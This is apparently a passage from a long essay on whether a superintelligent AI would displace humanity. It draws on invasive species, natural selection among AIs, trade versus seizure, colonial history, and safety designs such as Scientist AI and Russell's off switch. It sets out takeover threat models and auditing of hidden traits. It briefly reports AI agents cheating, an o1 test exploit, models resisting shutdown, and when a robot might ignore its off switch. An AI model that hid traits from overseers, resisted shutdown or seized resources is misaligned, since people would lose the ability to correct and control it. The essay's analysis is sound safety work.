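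Evidence from islands, on the other hand, exaggerates the risk to mainland animals, which are usually harder to wipe out. About 90% of the global extinctions in which introduced species were a major cause happened on islands, where many animals had evolved without predators like the ones that arrived. After the brown tree snake reached Guam, it eliminated the Guam flycatcher, a bird that lived nowhere else.

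It isn't clear which of these cases humans would resemble. Humans live on every continent, so no local disaster would kill them all. But, like the birds of Guam and Australia's giant marsupials, they would face a kind of newcomer they had never encountered, in this case a superintelligent AI.

Many introductions are also too recent to judge. Researchers record about 200 new alien species a year, and some newcomers stay rare for a long time before they spread. Residents can also disappear slowly. A tree may live for centuries after its seedlings have stopped surviving, so New Zealand could lose more plants than the three it has lost so far. Ecologists call these delayed losses an extinction debt.

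The same newcomer can have very different effects in different places. The sea walnut, a jelly-like animal, ate so much plankton in the Black Sea that it helped cause the anchovy population to collapse. It has also reached the Mediterranean, the Baltic and the North Sea, but no such collapse followed there. Roy and colleagues say that researchers don't understand well why the worst cases are so bad. An average over thousands of species is therefore a poor guide to any one species, and an even poorer guide to an AI.

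### Red and grey squirrels

In Britain, the North American grey squirrel took over the native red squirrel's niche. People released greys in Cheshire in 1876 and in many other places over the following decades. Britain now has about 2.7 million greys and fewer than 300,000 reds, most of them in Scotland.

Food explains part of this. Grey squirrels are larger than red squirrels, and they steal nuts that reds have buried. Robert Kenward and Jessica Holm showed in 1993 that greys also digest acorns much better than reds do, so an oak wood can feed more greys. When John Gurnell and colleagues compared woods with and without greys, adult reds stayed at about the same rate in both, but fewer young reds settled where greys were common. A population can disappear this way even if nothing drives out the adults, as with the Neanderthals.

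Disease explains much of the speed with which grey squirrels replaced reds. Many greys carry squirrelpox, a virus that seldom makes them ill but kills most of the reds that catch it, usually within weeks. Steven Rushton and colleagues estimated in 2006 that reds declined 17 to 25 times faster where greys carried the virus than where they didn't. Greys have also replaced reds over a large area of northern Italy, where researchers have not found squirrelpox, so competition was enough to displace the reds there.

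The pine marten, a native predator related to the weasel, has since reversed the result in some places. Gamekeepers had nearly wiped out martens in much of Britain and Ireland. Emma Sheehy and Colin Lawton reported in 2014 that as martens recovered in the Irish midlands, grey squirrels almost disappeared from about 9,000 square kilometres and red squirrels came back. Sheehy and others later found a similar pattern in Scotland. Martens eat both species, but reds evolved alongside them. In an experiment in Northern Ireland, reds became more cautious at feeders that smelled of marten, and greys did not.

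Grey squirrels may be slightly better than reds at solving problems. In a small experiment that Pizza Ka Yee Chow and colleagues published in 2018, 91% of greys and 62% of reds eventually solved a difficult food puzzle, though the reds that succeeded were quicker. Better problem-solving may help greys find food in new places. But greys declined when the martens returned, even though they were as clever as before. Acorns, a virus and a predator explain the case fairly well without differences in intelligence.

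The martens also show how much a third party can matter. If there were many AIs and people faced a conflict with one, the others might hold it back. The "brain in a box" scenario assumes that the AI has no equal that could do this.

### Do bigger brains help a newcomer?

There is better evidence that intelligence helps animals settle in new places. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed more than 600 attempts to introduce birds around the world. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, and the researchers traced the advantage to innovation, such as trying new foods. In 2008 Sol and other colleagues found the same tendency in more than 400 introductions of mammals, even after allowing for the number of animals released and how varied the species' habitats were.

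Birds and mammals evolved large brains separately, so the agreement between the two studies makes the result more convincing. But in 2007 John Drake found no such link in introduced fish, whose success depended more on how many eggs they laid and how they cared for their young. Brain size is also only a rough measure of intelligence, even in birds.

More importantly, a newcomer can establish itself without displacing residents. If a clever bird settles in a new city by learning to open bins, the resident species may be no worse off. Sol's studies measured whether newcomers survived, not how they affected other species. They support the idea that an intelligent newcomer would be hard to remove, but they don't show that it would eliminate us.

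Some of the most destructive introduced species have no brain. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a skin disease caused by chytrid fungus, which people have spread around the world, contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species and the presumed extinction of 90.

### Natural selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, thinks AIs could come to resemble an invasive species. He argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) that this could happen because competition will shape AIs much as it shaped animals. Natural selection can work without genes, as long as individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more successors than others.

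Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI agent to buy supplies. Of these agents, 990 follow the rule "never break the law", and ten follow the looser rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The ten have more options, so they save slightly more money. Every month the companies replace their agents with copies of the ones that did well, and each agent with the looser rule is copied 1.1 times as often as each law-abiding agent.

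The ratio of rule-benders to law-abiders starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 10% a month. After 49 months the rule-benders are in the majority, and after 100 months they make up 99% of the agents. This can happen without anyone wanting it or knowing why the best agents save so much. If the companies updated their agents daily, the rule-benders would be in the majority in seven weeks.

Hendrycks gives the two rules as an example, but the numbers are not his. He expects selection to favour other traits too, such as appearing useful, being hard to switch off and gathering influence. An agent that a company has built into its daily operations will outlast one it can easily remove, whether or not the agent wants to last.

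Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, ask readers to imagine a new species of human that never dies of old age, becomes 30% faster at thinking and acting each year, and can produce an adult child instantly for a few thousand dollars. After ten years, its members would think and act nearly 14 times as fast. Ordinary people would be unlikely to stay in charge for long, although the example doesn't specify what the new species would do with its power.

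Hendrycks calls an AI's behaviour "selfish" if it spreads the AI's own information at others' expense, even without selfish intent. This makes the argument easier to defend but weakens its conclusion. He counts an AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless as selfish. By that standard the power loom was selfish too, but it posed no risk of ruling people because it couldn't plan. The danger comes from combining such behaviour with the ability to plan.

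Ecologists call a species invasive only if it does harm, so comparing AIs with invasive species assumes that AIs will do harm. The neutral comparison is with introduced species, about a tenth of which are known to do harm. I wouldn't put the chance of AI doing harm at a tenth on that basis, because AIs, unlike introduced species, get better at everything every year.

Hendrycks's argument also depends on there being many AIs, because selection can't favour one kind over another if there is only one machine. He expects a varied population, with no single system suddenly leaving the laboratory to take control of the world. He thinks competition would eliminate a paperclip maximiser, since an AI with such a senseless obsession would lose to AIs without one. Selection might have shaped the predecessors of a brain in a box, but once that AI had no rivals, its desires would have to come from somewhere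 else, such as its training.

### Who does the selecting?

Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that companies, not AIs, currently decide which systems to develop, copy and discard, just as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Dogs also meet all of Hendrycks's conditions, yet breeding made many of them tamer.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI development meets a minimal definition, which also covers breeding, but then predicts the traits that come from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They add that AI development is an odd sort of evolution because rival companies borrow one another's ideas and engineers sometimes redesign a system from scratch, whereas animals mostly inherit small changes from their parents. Hendrycks would answer that some resemblance between one generation and the next is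 enough for selection to happen. That is true, but the borrowing and redesigning make it much harder to predict where selection leads.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same point. It argues that people select AIs for being useful, which makes them submissive or sycophantic rather than domineering. On this view, the more likely danger is a chatbot that agrees with everything an unhappy user believes. This describes many chatbots well, but it fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face less well, because OpenAI had selected those for being useful too and had unintentionally rewarded cheating.

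Hendrycks answers the breeding objection in an appendix by arguing that people in a race don't choose freely. A company that gives up performance for safety may lose to one that doesn't, so competition determines much of what gets selected, even when a person formally makes the choice. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and later adopted a for-profit structure to raise money, and Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to concentrate on safety and then decided they had to sell products too. Hendrycks adds that a clever AI could hide the traits people were trying to remove, and that people might depend on some AIs too heavily to withdraw them.

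Boudry and Friederich find the argument that AIs would hide their selfishness nearly circular. An AI that hides its selfishness to survive must already be selfish, and the argument was supposed to explain how it became so. For selection to make AIs selfish, they would have to become a little more selfish in each generation without their developers ever noticing and responding. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

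The disagreement seems to depend on how often developers catch unwanted traits, as the purchasing agents illustrate. Suppose auditors find and delete 10% of the rule-benders each month. Each rule-bender then leaves only 0.99 copies (1.1 × 0.9) for every one that a law-abiding agent leaves, and the rule-benders slowly die out. If the rule-benders hide better and the auditors find only 5%, the figure is 1.045, and rule-benders become the majority after 105 months. The auditors have to catch a little over 9% a month to stop them from spreading. Boudry and Friederich are more convincing about definitions, but Hendrycks is right that breeders can lose control of a trait they can't see, especially if the trait is advantageous. Neither side knows how often developers would catch such traits, which experiments would have to measure.

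The two sides agree that AIs could become dangerous if they went feral, as domestic animals do when they escape and choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs could evolve into a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time. They add that such AIs might plan their own successors, so selection might not be blind. For the same reason, they don't think blind selection is the main worry in a sudden takeoff, where one machine redesigns itself.

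In a 2026 paper, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make a similar distinction between breeding and open competition. They warn that AIs able to evolve might become dangerous well before reaching human-level intelligence, just as viruses are dangerous without being intelligent. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) accepts the distinction but says such AIs are further off than the paper suggests.

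How bad an escape would be depends partly on where it happens. Roy and colleagues report that, over the past century, 88% of attempts to eradicate introduced species on 998 islands succeeded. Attempts were most likely to succeed when the population was small, slow to spread and isolated. Most attempts in the sea and in connected waterways failed. This suggests that an AI program confined to one machine would be easier to remove than one that had copied itself across the internet.

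## Trade or seizure: would the stronger party need what people have?

A grey squirrel can only take a red squirrel's acorns, but a machine could offer people something in exchange for what it wants. Whether it would trade depends on what it needs, whether people can supply it for little enough in return, and what the machine would lose by taking it by force.

### What AI and people both use

| Resource | What AI needs it for | What people need it for |
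|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Running and cooling chips | Heat, light, hospitals, factories |
| Land | Data centres, power stations, mines | Homes and food |
| Water | Cooling, making chips | Drinking and crops |
| Chips | Everything it does | Phones, cars and much else, but not survival |
| Human labour | Building and repairing all of the above | Nearly everything |

Electricity is the easiest of these to measure. In November 2025 the research firm Gartner estimated that data centres would use 448 terawatt-hours that year, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity, and forecast that they would use 980 in 2030. AI servers accounted for 93 of the 448, and Gartner expected them to use 432 in 2030.

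Data centres' power use in 2025 averaged about 51 gigawatts. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) puts the power of a human body at 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for everyone alive. Data centres therefore use about a sixteenth as much power as human bodies do. Bodies get their power from food, but crops and solar panels compete for the same sunlight.

People are already arguing over the electricity supply. PJM runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States and holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when demand peaks. The price for the year from June 2025 was about $270 per megawatt per day, more than nine times the price a year earlier. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost to existing and expected data centres, and households pay part of that through their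 bills. In January 2026 the White House and several governors urged PJM to make technology companies pay for new power stations.

Both sides in this dispute were people, and nobody seized anything. But a household can lose electricity to a richer buyer even when nobody uses force.

### How long would AI need people?

Richards and colleagues think AI's need for human labour makes conflict unlikely. They say people are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people, and that a superintelligence would presumably see this and try to preserve humanity. They expect mutualism, a relationship between species that benefits both.

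They allow one exception. If mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres all ran without human workers, a superintelligence might decide that people were a drain on resources. They expect full automation to take a long time because robots are improving more slowly than software. Each step towards it would also give people a chance to intervene.

But people might see each of these steps coming and take it anyway, because companies automate jobs to save on wages and governments worry that rival countries will do it first.

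The comparison with plants is also only partly reassuring. People would starve without plants, but have still cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age. Needing plants gives people a reason to keep enough of them, but not to spare any particular forest. Similarly, needing ten million technicians would give a machine a reason to feed them and their replacements, but not the other eight billion people.

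Still, the need for workers is a real protection against any machine that can plan ahead, for as long as the need lasts.

### A gain from trade can be too small to live on

A machine that was better than people at everything might still hire them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain why with the example of a lawyer and an accountant. Alice, the lawyer, bills $1,000 an hour. Betty, the accountant, would take an hour to do Alice's tax return and charge $300. Alice knows tax law and could do it herself in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of legal work, so hiring Betty saves her $200.

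Economists call this *comparative advantage*. Betty is slower than Alice at tax returns, but she gives up less by doing them. Salib and Goldstein think a superintelligence could be in Alice's position. If its time or computing power were extremely valuable, it would want to hand its less valuable work to somebody else.

Now suppose Alice can buy a program that does a tax return for $1. Betty can still get the work by charging 99 cents, and both of them still gain from the trade. But if Betty can do only eight returns a day, she earns at most $7.92, which isn't enough to live on if her food costs $10 a day. Comparative advantage means that both parties can gain from trade, but not that the weaker one can survive on what it earns.

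Yudkowsky makes this point with horses, which owners sent to glue factories when the horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull carts in 1960, and some farmers would have paid a little for that work.

Salib and Goldstein accept that wages could fall too low, and they think the outcome depends on what the machine is short of. Suppose it is short of electricity, and its robots can do a day's repairs with one kilowatt-hour. A human body uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, so a person doing the same repairs would use more energy than the robots. In that case, they say, the machine would have a strong incentive to take over the world's electricity and let people "starve in the dark."

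If the machine had plenty of electricity but too few chips, people would be much better off. They don't need advanced chips to live, so the machine could save its chips for its favourite work and pay people in energy or medicine. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful machine might be less likely to run short of energy, because it could work out how to build fusion reactors.

This is possible, but a shortage of chips may not last. Chip factories use electricity, land and minerals, which people also need. A machine that could build more factories could use those resources to make the chips it needs.

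Low wages alone wouldn't necessarily kill anyone. People who still had their farms could ignore the machine and feed one another, as they do now. People would be in danger if they lost their farms, either by selling them or because the machine seized them.

### When taking is cheaper

A machine with no concern for people would take what they have if

*p* × *V* − *C* > *T*

where *p* is its chance of success, *V* is the value to it of what people own, *C* is the expected cost of the conflict, and *T* is what it would gain by continuing to trade. The cost includes weapons, damage to the things it wants, and whatever it would lose if it failed.

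Suppose *V* is 100 and *T* is 30. If the machine has a 60% chance of winning and would lose 40 by fighting, taking is worth 20 and trade is better. If its chance rises to 95% and its losses fall to 5, taking is worth 90 and becomes the better choice, even though the machine's goal and the value of human work haven't changed.

Salib and Goldstein use a similar calculation to show why even enemies can often find a deal that is better for both than fighting. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40% from fighting. Both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each more than 40%.

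A larger gap in power makes the weaker side's share much smaller. If the machine had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, it could expect to end up with about 98% of them by fighting, so people could bargain for at most about 2%. That might still be enough to live well. But the machine would have to keep its promise even as it grew stronger, and at some point it could take the remaining 2% with little loss to itself.

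### A little sunlight

Some optimists answer that space has so many resources that a superintelligence would have no reason to take Earth's. Yudkowsky argues against this idea in his 2024 essay. He imagines a machine surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the machine would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77.

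Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. The stranger couldn't count on selling him a biscuit for $77 either, even if Arnault valued it that highly, because he can buy the same biscuit elsewhere for much less. Likewise, people could trade for their sunlight only if they could use it to produce more of what the machine wanted than the machine could produce with the same sunlight.

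Yudkowsky's colleague Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that living things are a store of energy. By his own rough recollection, burning every living thing on a square metre of land yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on it. That is little energy, but a machine completely indifferent to life would have no reason to give it up.

The argument assumes that at least one machine would want all the light it could get. Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect this. Companies would replace an AI that was content with one solar panel, because it would make them less money. And a machine with a hundred desires would keep wanting more energy if extra energy could always satisfy just one of them a little better. He also points to a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found another weakness, started the program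 itself and made it print the answer.

Yudkowsky's essay also appears on the forum LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* ("ASIs" are artificial superintelligences), where readers argued about it at length in the comments. Several cited the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks a superintelligence might care about people slightly. That could be enough if saving them took less than a billionth of its resources.

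One reader pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity. As a share of his fortune, that is more than a million times Earth's share of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, and that a machine would have no obvious reason to choose humanity. Another reader thought the stranger with the biscuit was the wrong comparison, and that humanity would be more like the founder of a tiny company that Arnault had taken over, asking him to keep paying the $77 a year it used to earn. Most people would find that request hard to refuse, but the same may not be true of a machine.

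Others questioned whether slight concern would be enough. A machine might be willing to give up a tiny share of its resources to save humanity, but find that it had to give up much more. The figure of less than a billionth applies only to a machine that already controls the Sun's output. At first, nearly all the metal, factories and power stations it could reach would be on Earth, and sparing the planet might delay it by years. A machine might also care about people in a way they would hate, for example by keeping them permanently drugged and smiling.

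Yudkowsky is right that if a machine placed no value on people, plentiful resources would not protect them. His essay doesn't show that a machine would place no value on people, and he says that is a separate argument.

### Shared law

Hanson doubts that people need machines to care about them. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, he argued that sharing values with future machines matters less than living under laws that both we and they can accept. He has compared people in an economy run by machines to retirees. Younger workers could overpower retirees and take their savings, but they rarely try, because the laws that protect those savings also protect everyone else's property.

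This argument depends on many machines owning things and trading with one another. If they robbed people, each would have to worry about which group would be robbed next. A single machine with no rivals would not have that worry, and nobody could make it obey the law.

Even if there were many machines, they might agree to protect only one another's property. European empires generally recognised one another's property while they took land from people in the Americas, Africa and Australia. Workers have a personal reason to protect pensions because they expect to retire. Machines would have no similar reason to protect people's property, since they would not expect to become human.

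Fraud is another problem. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked how a society could respect the property of dogs when nobody could check whether a dog understood what it was giving away. A superintelligence might similarly get everything people own through contracts they signed willingly, and strict enforcement of those contracts would make this easier.

### Contracts with AIs

Salib and Goldstein go further than Hanson's general case for law and propose specific rights for AIs. They start with a game between people and an AI that has roughly human ability but different goals. Each side can attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking includes switching the AI off or retraining it.

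| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People ignore the AI** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. So they do better by attacking in either case, and the same is true of the AI. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and Salib and Goldstein think current law creates one, because an AI is the property of a company that may delete it at any time.

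A treaty not to fight would be unenforceable, because the winner of a war would leave no court in which to sue. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Suppose each deal is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000. A war can happen only once, but trade can continue, and after 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001.

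The sum assumes that each side values later gains as much as immediate ones and is sure the trade will last. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for discounting would generally just mean more deals were needed. That holds only if the discount is very small. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, the total never reaches 5,000, because even an endless series is worth only 3,000. With their numbers, peace is worth more than fighting only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. An AI that expected to be able to win easily next year would have little reason to give weight to trade it might do in the following century.

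Rights also wouldn't remove the danger of mutual attack. If people expect the AI to attack, their best response is to attack, even with contracts available. Salib and Goldstein hope the law would help both sides expect peace. They would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their affairs private, because each could suddenly change the balance of power.

Some evidence suggests that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. They also cite a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as to conflict. But in these cases both sides were human and could usually hurt each other.

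Salib and Goldstein don't claim that their proposal would work against a machine strong enough to defeat humanity while losing almost nothing. If the first AI that people considered for rights were that strong, they write, "We are dead either way." They expect that a machine would need extraordinary abilities to do this, because it would have to win before people could damage what it wanted. In a footnote, they suggest a system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to the AI if it took over.

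A brain in a box is close to the machine they exclude. It has no rivals, and a takeoff lasting only weeks would leave little time for 1,667 deals. Contracts look much more useful if AIs improve slowly and stay near human ability for years. Hanson's shared law could survive a larger gap between people and machines, as long as the machines were evenly matched with one another and couldn't easily exclude people from it.

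### Mexico and West Africa

European expansion is a rough test of these ideas, because Europeans met some societies they could conquer easily and others they could not. The differences in power came from weapons, ships, organisation and disease, not intelligence.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and he had a great deal of help in defeating the Aztec Empire. Tlaxcala, a state at war with the Aztecs, fought Cortés and then joined him. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed many of its people, including the new ruler, Cuitláhuac. When Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies.

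The Spaniards wanted gold, tribute and labour, so they had reason to keep people alive. Yet by most estimates the population of central Mexico fell by more than 80% in the century after the conquest, mainly because of epidemics that nobody knew how to stop, and forced labour made matters worse. Being useful did not save most people from harm that their conquerors did not want to cause. Tlaxcala did better than its neighbours for a time, since Spain rewarded its help with a degree of self-government and relief from some demands.

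In the 1440s the Portuguese raided the coast of West Africa to capture people and sell them as slaves. The historian John Thornton describes how African forces in small boats defeated several raids. In 1446 they killed the captain Nuno Tristão and most of his crew. Ten years later the Portuguese crown sent Diogo Gomes to make peace with rulers on the coast, and trade largely replaced raiding there. In 1482 the Portuguese needed the local ruler's permission to build a fort at Elmina, in modern Ghana.

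Disease had the opposite effect there. Malaria and yellow fever killed so many newly arrived Europeans that for centuries few tried to live far from the coast. African rulers also had armies that Europeans couldn't easily beat, and buying their gold was cheaper than mining it.

This supports Salib and Goldstein's claim that a party that can't win easily has reason to trade. But the trade benefited only the traders. Africans and Europeans both profited from selling captives, and over the following centuries Atlantic slave ships took about 12.5 million people from Africa. A superintelligence could likewise offer excellent terms to the few people who owned its chip factories while everyone else suffered.

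The trade also did not protect African states once conquest became easier. In the 19th century quinine reduced deaths from malaria, steamboats carried soldiers up the rivers, and machine guns let small armies defeat large ones. European governments, competing with one another, expanded their control from about a tenth of Africa in 1870 to about nine tenths by 1914. This took less than 50 years, after more than 400 years of trade. A machine that kept improving itself could move from trade to seizure much faster.

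## Designs that remove or change the machine's desires

Trade protects people only while a machine would lose more than it gained by seizing their property. People would be safer with a machine that didn't want their property, or that wanted them to keep it. Some researchers would build AI with no large desires, and others would try to choose its desires more carefully.

### Many services instead of one agent

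In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI doesn't have to be an agent with ambitions. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that perform particular tasks. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of a future Google Translate that handles puns in hundreds of languages better than any human translator, but has no wish to take over the world or even to get better at translating.

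Suppose a town wants a bridge. One service proposes designs, another estimates their cost, a third looks for flaws, and the council chooses. Together the services might be far better at building bridges than any engineer, but none needs a goal beyond its own job. AI research would also become a set of services, so progress could be very fast without any machine rewriting itself.

Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to limit the scope of the instrumental convergence thesis. If intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal, an intelligent system could have the goal of translating one page by five o'clock on one computer. That system would have little reason to acquire the world's steel. The deadline would also keep it from checking its work forever, as the machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips does.

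Advice is harder to make safe. If developers reward an AI investment adviser whenever its clients make money, it can earn more reward by giving better advice or by frightening clients into obeying. Drexler proposes an adviser that predicts the results of each option and whose score doesn't depend on which one the client chooses, so it would gain nothing by pressuring clients. He concedes that competition might still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

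Some jobs seem to need general intelligence. Slate Star Codex gives the example of planning a defence against nuclear attack, which has few past examples to learn from and requires common sense about many subjects. Drexler answers that a system can know a lot about the world and still do only one job. Language models support his answer, but they weaken the idea that each task will have its own program. According to the review, in 2019 there was no reason to write one AI that both translated languages and played Go. By 2026 a single language model could translate, write software and discuss a contract.

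Drexler also expects somebody to build a dangerous agent eventually, and hopes that superintelligent services will by then help people detect and contain it. This hope is reasonable if AI improves gradually, but the services wouldn't help against a brain in a box that became superintelligent before they did.

### An AI that predicts and does nothing else

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposes a single powerful system with no desires. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI. It would explain what it observed and estimate probabilities, but it would not act on the world to achieve goals.

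The design responds to two parts of current training. Language models first imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and then learn by trial and error to do whatever earns a reward. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio blames both for the behaviour of agents in 2026.

Scientist AI would avoid imitating people by separating what they say from what is true. If a company announces that its product is safe, the training data records only that the company said so. The system must then explain why the company said it, which may be because the product is safe or because the company wants to sell more of it. Similarly, the system could learn why people beg for their lives without learning to do the same.

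To avoid the problem with rewards, developers would not train Scientist AI on the results of its own answers. Suppose an AI predicts that a bank will fail, depositors panic and the bank fails. If developers rewarded this as a correct prediction, the AI could learn to make alarming predictions that come true because people believe them. Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data, so it would get no reward for causing the panic. Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking it about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist.

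The system could also judge the actions of other AIs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that compares the odds of harm from acting with the odds from doing nothing. Suppose the chance of serious harm is 1% if an AI installs a software patch and 0.1% if it doesn't. Installing the patch raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 1 to 99, or about tenfold. The guardrail uses the natural logarithm of this ratio, which is about 2.3, so it would block the patch if the limit were 1.

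The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose all the predictors that training could produce are grouped by how well they fit the data. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some predictors over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could accidentally increase this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

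*R* might be so small because a harmful plan could require the guardrail to make many mistakes. If a plan needed it to classify 30 dangerous steps as safe, and a faulty predictor made each mistake independently half the time, it would make all 30 only about once in a billion tries. But mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that underestimated the danger of every new toxin could get all 30 wrong at once. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both *C* and *R* to be small, but nobody has measured them in a system of this kind.

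The argument also leaves out deliberate misuse and the safety of any agent that people build around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding other, partly independent controls.

### Do customers want tools or agents?

An AI that only answers questions leaves people to do everything else. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more intelligent, efficient and economically valuable than such tools. An agent can choose what to learn from, much like a researcher who can choose which book to read next and so will usually learn more than one limited to a fixed pile.

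*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool AI might recommend that it be made an agent. Suppose a factory owner asks the AI for the best plan to double production with the resources he has. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it run the factory, which would make it an agent.

Companies are buying agents. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. In the same survey of 1,719 people, 12% reported expanding the use of agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

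Drexler claims in a section heading that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value". That looks wrong, at least for large companies. But an agent that resets passwords is closer to one of his services than to a brain in a box. The market shows demand for systems that act, but it is much less clear that buyers want systems with desires of their own. Demand could still lead to such systems, as Byrnes expects, once companies want machines to do jobs that take years.

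Bengio proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail for the agents that companies build anyway. A guardrail might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, since even the agents noted that it was outside their authority. But the guardrail would have had to check every action, including messages on a board that the agents weren't supposed to have. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A small group would therefore have to match the most capable AI companies or persuade them to help.

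There is little evidence yet about how well this would work. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Russell's off switch

Stuart Russell would let a machine act but make it uncertain about its goal. The machine would aim to give people what they want, but would have to learn what that is from their behaviour. He told Carroll that a passenger who says "take me to the airport" doesn't mean no matter what. If an earthquake has destroyed the bridge, a good driver doesn't plunge into the bay, or take a 200-mile detour and arrive an hour after the flight has left.

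A machine like this could have a reason to let people switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues showed this in a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, and Russell's book *Human Compatible* gives a numerical example. Robbie, a robot, is thinking of booking a hotel for Harriet. Robbie believes the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to +60.

| What Robbie does | Average value to Harriet |
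|---|---|
| Books the hotel at once | 10 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Proposes the booking and lets Harriet decide | 18 |

The last figure is higher because Harriet knows what she wants. There is a 60% chance that she likes the plan, in which case it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she switches Robbie off and loses nothing, so the expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18. Robbie wants what is best for her, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone.

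But suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, whatever the plan is worth. Asking her is then worth 12.8, still more than 10. If she is wrong more than about 31% of the time, Robbie does better by ignoring her.

The range also shrinks as Robbie learns. Suppose it becomes sure that the booking is worth between −5 and +25. Going ahead is still worth 10 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Harriet first raises that to only about 10.4. If she makes mistakes more than about 4% of the time, Robbie has a reason to go ahead without her. A superintelligence would probably be very confident and regard people as quite unreliable, so it might have little reason to obey the off switch.

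A machine is sometimes right to ignore the switch. A self-driving car shouldn't stop on a motorway because a toddler presses a button. If Robbie's estimates are accurate, Harriet also loses at most 5 by being overruled. The danger is that Robbie could be confident and wrong. If the booking is actually worth −40, Robbie would see the least reason to respect the switch just when Harriet most needs it. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that programming mistakes in the machine's beliefs about human preferences could produce this result.

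Russell replies that designers should never let the machine completely rule out preferences that people might have. This would help, but designers would still have to get the machine's starting beliefs roughly right, which could be nearly as hard as getting its goal right. So far, the off-switch result is mainly mathematical. Current language models learn something about preferences from people's ratings, but Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which such models resisted shutdown.

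### Objectives with guardrails

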